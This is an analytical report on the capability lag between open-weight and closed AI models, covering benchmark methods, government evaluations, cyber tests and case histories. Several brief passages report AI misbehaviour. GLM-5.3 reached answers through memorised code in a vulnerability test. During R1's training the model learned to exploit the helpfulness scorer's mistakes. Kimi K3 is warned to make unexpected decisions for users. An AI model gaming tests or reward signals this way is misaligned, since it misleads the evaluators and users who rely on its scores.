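| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 |

The WeirdML team measures a lag of 4.3 months between o1-preview and the first R1. It divides most benchmarks into steps of five percentage points and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a step to when an open-weight model does. R1 crossed several steps that o1-preview had crossed first, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

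This method can hide small differences. By the developers' own figures, R1 scored slightly lower than o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, but both scored between 70% and 75%, so the method treats them as level. The January 2025 figure excludes any step that R1 failed to reach. The lag for that step keeps growing until a later open-weight model reaches it, and the longer lag is then counted under that model's date.

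SemiAnalysis starts from the same day in September 2024 but averages its tests before comparing models, so R1's weaker results lowered its total and left it 12.1 points short. The May version closed the gap with a score of 78, which makes the lag 8.5 months. The estimates of 4.3 and 8.5 months differ only because the shorter one counts the first R1 as a match.

R1 beat o1-preview by four points on ECI, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. The backward-looking rule applied earlier to Kimi K3 gives a third estimate of the lag. The first closed model to score at least as high as R1 was the full o1, released 34 days before R1, so R1 was about one month behind the frontier at release. This lag is shorter than 4.3 months because R1 scored well above o1-preview.

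The May version was also an improvement, but DeepSeek's backward-looking lag grew to 5.3 months because OpenAI and Google had released better models in the meantime. The May version falls just short of o1, which was already old by late May.

### Lags among the closed laboratories

The leading closed laboratories often overtake one another within weeks. By Epoch AI's dates, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 after 16 days. Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days that autumn before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days, though by less than a point, well within the margin of error.

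A lab that matches a rival's last model may still not take the lead. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which came within a tenth of a point of the eight-week-old GPT-5.2 Pro. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored about a point higher.

Such short lags are possible only because these firms release models so often. Cloutier and colleagues count a release from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the agent era, down from every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. A firm that releases a model twice a year can be months behind on an index even if its unreleased work is close to the frontier.

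Some closed laboratories were further behind in August 2026 than the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, had been at its launch a month earlier. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. By the same rule, Google's highest-scoring model on ECI, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 5.3 months behind when it came out, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, was 6.2 months behind. Google's figure partly reflects its release schedule, because Flash is its smaller and cheaper line and Google had not released a new Pro model since February.

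### Unreleased models and release delays

All these lags are measured between public releases, so they exclude any model that a leader has not released. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

For released models, the lag between the ends of training equals the lag between releases, plus the leader's delay between training and release, minus the follower's. For example, if a follower released its model four months after the leader, and the leader had waited 114 days after training while the follower waited 30, the follower finished training 6.8 months after the leader.

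Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days from the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, to the release of Fable 5. They compare this with the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, in response to the objection that catching up only looks faster now because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Zhipu do. If the leaders' delays have become shorter, their lead at the end of training has shrunk by more than the release dates suggest. But the comparison covers only two models, and the date training ended is assumed for one of them. Neither is among the agent models for which SemiAnalysis reports how long rivals took to catch up.

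OpenAI's o3 shows how much the starting date can matter. OpenAI announced an early version on 20 December 2024 but did not release the model until 16 April 2025. On 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.5 became the first open-weight model to beat o3 on ECI, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. For a customer choosing between models, the release date is the relevant one. The announcement date is better for judging how long OpenAI had been ahead, though still too late, because OpenAI must have trained the model before announcing it.

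## Government and held-out tests of claimed parity

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a set of tests it had committed to in advance and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

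CAISI's scores, in percent, show where the difference comes from:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
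| PortBench (software) | private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, which are public. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, a private test CAISI built, and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions only a few outsiders may have seen. Secrecy doesn't fully explain these gaps, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test that DeepSeek's report had left out, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks.

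### Why equal scores can hide unequal ability

Models train on much of the public web, which includes test questions and the code that testers build on. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some runs it only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation can inflate the leaders' scores too.

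Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in RL environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and fast followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the followers to keep up on any test that an environment can imitate, but to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where data are harder to get. Models gain real skills from this training, but those skills may be narrower than their test scores suggest.

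Test settings also affect scores. Zhipu (Z.ai) recommends a prompt that tells its model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and the software around the model. A comparison between one firm's published score and another tester's result may therefore reflect the set-up more than the models.

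A developer can also publish a flattering selection of tests. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None of the 35 tested long documents, cyber skills, biology or chemistry, and they included little serious mathematics. In early results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hard mathematics benchmark, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

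Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of 30 school competition problems, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%.

### Comparing public and private benchmarks

In a 2026 study, the WeirdML team measured how far open-weight models lag on nine public and eight private benchmarks, taking about 110 measurements in all. The team estimated a lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. If the difference is real, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half.

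The team timed how long open-weight models took to cross each score threshold after a closed model had, as with o1-preview and R1. If the same two models accounted for several thresholds on a benchmark, the team counted the pair once. It rejected a measurement if a model missing from the benchmark would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 initially judged which measurements to keep. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include a measurement it had rejected.

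The size of the difference is uncertain for several reasons. People who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. A host may serve a model badly without anyone noticing, which would make followers look worse on private tests in particular. On only six of the 17 benchmarks did one independent party run every model in a comparable way, and four relied largely on scores that developers reported or submitted. Some private tests were not fully private, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions and ARC's tasks pass through the closed laboratories' servers. Either exposure could have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the apparent lag.

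The two groups of benchmarks also test different subjects. The team found the longest lags in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so it could not separate the effect of the subject from the effect of keeping a benchmark private.

The seven-month lag on Epoch AI's furniture test is also longer than the team's public figure. The test uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. Developers are less likely to have trained their models for this subject than for coding, but scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

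### CAISI's estimates of the overall lag

CAISI avoids the hosting problem by downloading open models' weights and running them on its own servers. It then checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

CAISI combines its tests using the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's index but leaves out the slope, so its formula treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

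CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine that CAISI ran on V4, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI would have found a shorter lag if it had given the puzzles less weight.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The shorter lag, down from eight months, is weak evidence of catching up, because the GLM-5.2 assessment had no abstract-reasoning test. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 41.7%, no better than V4, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

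The six-month estimate is close to the 6.9 months calculated from Epoch AI's scores for the same model, and well above the 3.4 months from Artificial Analysis. CAISI's earlier work suggests that followers progress unevenly. In November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### Cyber skills

Governments have tested models' hacking skills more thoroughly than any other capability, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between leading and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get the same capabilities without safeguards.

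AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks for people ranging from technically minded novices to specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The two kinds of test together put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for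 open models released between January and September 2025.

That improvement is a poor guide to what happens next, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has recorded. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it did not tune the tests to them. It gave every model the same number of tokens, but at list prices a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, though repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

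A week after Kimi K3 launched, the British and American governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and gets credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

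ExploitBench is public, so hidden questions cannot explain this gap. Moonshot had simply not published any cyber results. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI stress that these results are preliminary and that K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

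Zhipu released GLM-5.3 less than a month later. Zhipu reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, a bug-finding test on which Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored lower than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

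Outside testers confirmed a large part of the claim. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic also tested the model, and in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

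The two models were also close on a private Anthropic benchmark. According to a passage that Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. So followers do not always fall far behind on private tests, although these tasks use open-source programs and GLM-5.3 may remember some of the code. The finding helps Anthropic by supporting its warnings about open-weight models, but it also shows how briefly Anthropic's lead in this skill lasted. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and nearly six months after Anthropic's employees first had access to a model of that name.

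The lag is longer across a wider range of cyber tests. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Zhipu had nearly caught up at writing exploits, but not at everything else an attack requires.

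### Evidence from real work

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The tasks are closer to ordinary work than exam questions are. Under METR's older method, Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. But METR has tested few Chinese models, and its newer data set contained none when *louismegatron's shortform* used the older data to calculate how many attempts a Chinese model would need to equal one attempt by the American leader.

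If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 30% of the time therefore has a 51% chance over two attempts. Two attempts were enough for the weaker model to match the stronger one in most of the pairs, though not for Kimi K2 Thinking to match Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that Opus completed half the time, according to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*. The calculation overstates how much a second attempt helps, because a model that fails for lack of a skill will probably fail again. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy when software tests can check the answer but expensive when an expert has to read it.

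Followers do very well on web design in blind comparisons, where users choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led Arena's web-development ranking in April 2026 with 1,565 points, while GLM-5.1 had 1,534 and Kimi K2.6 had 1,529. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point gap means users would prefer Opus to Kimi about 55% of the time. In July, Kimi K3 took first place, ahead of Fable 5. However, these votes favor attractive web pages, and users may not notice faults that appear only when the page is in use. On Arena's ranking of long agent tasks, the later Kimi K3.1 Pro came only thirteenth.

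Results on harder programming projects are mixed. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another language, using hidden tests to check the result. V4 and GLM-5.2 both did poorly on it. But on FrontierSWE, which uses difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips, according to scaling01.

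Developers' reports suggest that the remaining weakness is reliability. Lambert finds that open-weight models handle long contexts less well and require users to restart agent sessions more often. But Lambert thinks it naive to attribute their scores to overfitting alone, and calls them "genuinely strong models". High scores can mislead about closed models too. Gemini 3 did very well on benchmarks, but by April 2026 few people were using it for agent work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how a model as small as GLM-5.3 could match the leading public American models is that Z.ai is very good at its job.

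### The testers' interests, and when being behind is good enough

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American firms to win, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. A Chinese institute with its own private tests might rank the models differently. Politics can also affect publication. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*.

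There are some reasons to trust CAISI's numbers anyway. It has published results that favour Chinese firms. For example, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also estimated that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were level with Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. Britain is an American ally, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the two institutes used different tests. Private firms' benchmarks need checking too. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced Epoch AI's verdicts on eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and too little was disclosed about the other four to judge them.

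For many customers the exact lag may not matter. A company that needs routine code or summaries gains little from a better model once a cheap one is good enough. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic made its money. By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

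The same is true of attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the corrected version of Firefox reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed a single click from the victim.

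## Case histories of rivals catching up

OpenAI's strongest competitors took almost a year to match GPT-4. After later advances in reasoning, video and coding, rivals caught up in about four or five months, by at least one measure.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It published the model's test results but withheld its size, design, training data and the amount of computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. It also disclosed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. Rivals could infer that building a much larger model was less risky than it seemed.

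The usual benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 78.5% in July 2023, and xAI's Grok-1 reached 73% in November. On 6 December Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0%, but Google had let the model work through each question 32 times. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the same method. When each model answered only once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini Ultra became available to customers on 8 February 2024, nearly 11 months after GPT-4's release.

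Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, 11.7 months after GPT-4. Opus barely beat GPT-4 on MMLU but scored 50.4% to GPT-4's 35.7% on the science questions of GPQA. Anthropic used GPT-4's original scores for this comparison and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version did better. But later that month, Opus narrowly passed the newer versions in Arena's blind comparisons.

Inflection AI, a startup that raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, came close to matching GPT-4 but still failed. In March 2024, it reported that its newest model achieved 94% of GPT-4's average score using 40% as much training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff.

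Open-weight developers took longer. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B 16.3 months after GPT-4, along with a long paper on how it had built the model. By then OpenAI's flagship was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, seven and a half months after its release, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on tests run by Cloutier and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also came close, with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. Catching up was easier because OpenAI had designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

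### o1 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI disclosed more about o1 than about GPT-4. It hid the reasoning traces from customers, but its September 2024 announcement included several complete examples. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning.

Rivals already had much of what they needed to match o1. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier research on rewarding individual steps of reasoning had hinted at its direction, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more computing time per answer. DeepSeek had published its group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1.

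On 20 November DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite on its chat site. It scored 52.5% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 44.6% for o1-preview. Eight days later Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% with only 32 billion parameters. QwQ was weaker in science, scoring 65.2% on GPQA Diamond against o1-preview's 73.3%, and Alibaba warned that the model could switch languages or get stuck in circular reasoning. Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, came out on 19 December and let users read its reasoning.

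Two followers had outscored o1-preview on one mathematics exam within 11 weeks of its release, but neither had matched it in every area. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and on the same day Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5% on the AIME to R1's 79.8%. Moonshot published its method but not the model's weights. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek and acknowledged that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

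Other rich labs were slower. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in late February. Meta released Llama 4 in April, and Cloutier and colleagues think it ended what momentum R1 had given open-weight models.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a paper in January 2025 and in a fuller, peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave its pre-trained V3 model problems with checkable answers and told it to write out its reasoning before the answer. The model earned points for a correct answer and for keeping to this format.

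To compare R1-Zero's 16 attempts at a question, the training program gave each one an advantage *A*, calculated from its score *r*:

*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so the model learns most from rare successes. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions have to be hard for the model but not impossible.

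Training favours attempts with a positive advantage, but the algorithm limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier copy. During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this behaviour.

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and trained it in four stages:

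1. Staff collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, partly by rewriting R1-Zero's correct answers, and fine-tuned the base model on them. This model scored only 59.0% on the AIME.
2. DeepSeek ran RL again, with an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the question. The score rose to 74.0%.
3. It had the improved model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other everyday tasks, then fine-tuned on the whole collection. The score rose to 78.1%.
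4. A last round of RL combined checkable problems with general requests, which separate models scored for helpfulness and safety. R1 finished at 79.8%.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics. The extra training stages mostly made it more pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried rewarding each reasoning step separately and searching through a tree of possible solutions, as game-playing programs do, and that both approaches had failed. This could save other laboratories the trouble of trying them. DeepSeek released the weights but not the training data.

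### Video generation

OpenAI showed Sora on 15 February 2024 with sample videos up to a minute long. Its technical report explained the general approach. Sora cuts video into small patches of space and time, and a transformer gradually turns random noise into patches that fit the user's description. OpenAI left out the details, but William Peebles, one of Sora's lead researchers, had co-written a public paper on this type of model in 2022.

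Three followers got video generators to customers before OpenAI did. The Chinese video app company Kuaishou opened Kling to invited users on 6 June, 3.7 months after OpenAI demonstrated Sora. Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone six days later, and Runway began selling Gen-3 Alpha on 1 July. OpenAI did not release Sora until 9 December, about six months after Kling opened.

Only OpenAI's group of testers could run Sora, so it was hard to say whether these products had matched it. When Meta described its Movie Gen model in October, it had to compare its results with videos OpenAI had chosen to publish. Meta published a detailed paper on Movie Gen but did not release the model.

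The lead then changed hands. Google released Veo 2 a week after Sora, and on 20 May 2025 it introduced Veo 3, which generated matching sound. In June, Seedance 1.0 from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took first place in Artificial Analysis' blind comparisons, though its clips were silent. OpenAI responded to Veo 3 with Sora 2 on 30 September, 4.4 months after Veo 3's release. ByteDance also added sound, and in February 2026 it launched Seedance 2.0, which accepted a mix of text, images, video and audio. In March OpenAI, which had started the race about two years earlier, announced that it would close Sora.

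### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and did not disclose its size or training method. Customers bought it together with Claude Code, software that lets the model read files, run commands and correct its own work. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Opus 4.5 scored 49 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in January 2026. GPT-5.2 led with 51, and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, scored 42.

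Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had reached 54 by the end of April. That put them ahead of the January leaders but behind GPT-5.5, which was by then at 60. Kimi K2.6 also passed Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' agent tests after 4.8 months.

Moonshot had been working on agents long before Opus 4.5 appeared. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), published in July 2025, describes a large system for generating practice tasks for agents, followed by RL in real and simulated environments. K2.6 kept K2's size of one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

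Z.ai also made progress without a bigger model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, from June, 11 points above GLM-5.1, although both have 744 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000, so some of the improvement came from longer answers.

### Kimi K3 and the claims made for it

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2.6. Most of these parameters belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability.

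Moonshot itself claimed less than many commentators did. It acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. These are three of the coding scores it published:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
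| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Moonshot ran K3 in its own agent software for the first two tests and took several of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards. The choice of software made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 with different agent software, but it could matter more on the other tests.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, called K3 possibly the biggest release of the year, according to *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China's lag had shrunk from 6–8 months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The analyst Patrick Moorhead thought people were overreacting, as they had to DeepSeek's R1. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi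 model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability in real work.

The claim that K3 was a few weeks behind holds on one index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. K3 came out 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 37 days after its Fable 5, so scaling01 puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. The longer estimate is the better guide to general ability, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index. The shorter estimate may be more relevant to a company buying a coding agent.

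At the end of July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations still thought China was six to eight months behind. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), he cites the British and American cyber tests and the White House's allegation that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories.

One developer's experience falls between these estimates. In *Open models recap*, a podcast by Lambert and Brand, Brand judged K3 roughly equal to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, then about three to four months old, for work on a programming framework. K3's code was simpler and easier to read, but OpenAI's coding agent found unusual cases that K3 had missed. K3 was also much slower, partly because Moonshot's servers were overloaded.

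K3 wasn't especially cheap either. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis measured K3's cost at $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) sharply contrasts the K3 and R1 launches on price, since DeepSeek had sold R1 as a discount alternative. K3's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. Anyone can download K3, but few can run it, and Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI chips.

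### After K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August with better coding, and Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's improvement to much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once. The gains were largest on tasks where an agent must carry out a series of actions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Franzen reports a rise from 13% to 67%. On the physics test CritPt, the score rose only from 23% to 25%.

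Even in Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points and GPT-6 Astra by 30 on scientific computing tasks. Further training had made it very good at some kinds of agent work but had not brought the rest up to the same level.

When Artificial Analysis introduced its harder index in late October, the best models with downloadable weights scored 32 and the leader scored 58. Moonshot cut that gap from 26 points to 12 when it posted K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

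The next models may take longer. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders, reports that Z.ai has moved its target for releasing GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year and may slip into 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027 if the company loses access to computing power abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were reportedly crucial to K3's development, and a new American rule requires an export licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that offers Chinese firms more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s.

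### The cases compared

| Leader | Follower | Lag in months | Follower's parameters | Basis for the match | What the follower published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.7 | undisclosed | Anthropic's tests, users' votes | test results |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1-405B | 16.3 | 405 billion | independent indices | weights, detailed method |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 | 671 billion | public benchmarks | weights, detailed method |
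| o1-preview | Kimi k1.5 | 4.3 | undisclosed | Moonshot's tests | detailed method |
| Sora (demonstration) | Kling | 3.7 | undisclosed | sample videos | little |
| Veo 3 | Sora 2 | 4.4 | undisclosed | video with matching sound | little |
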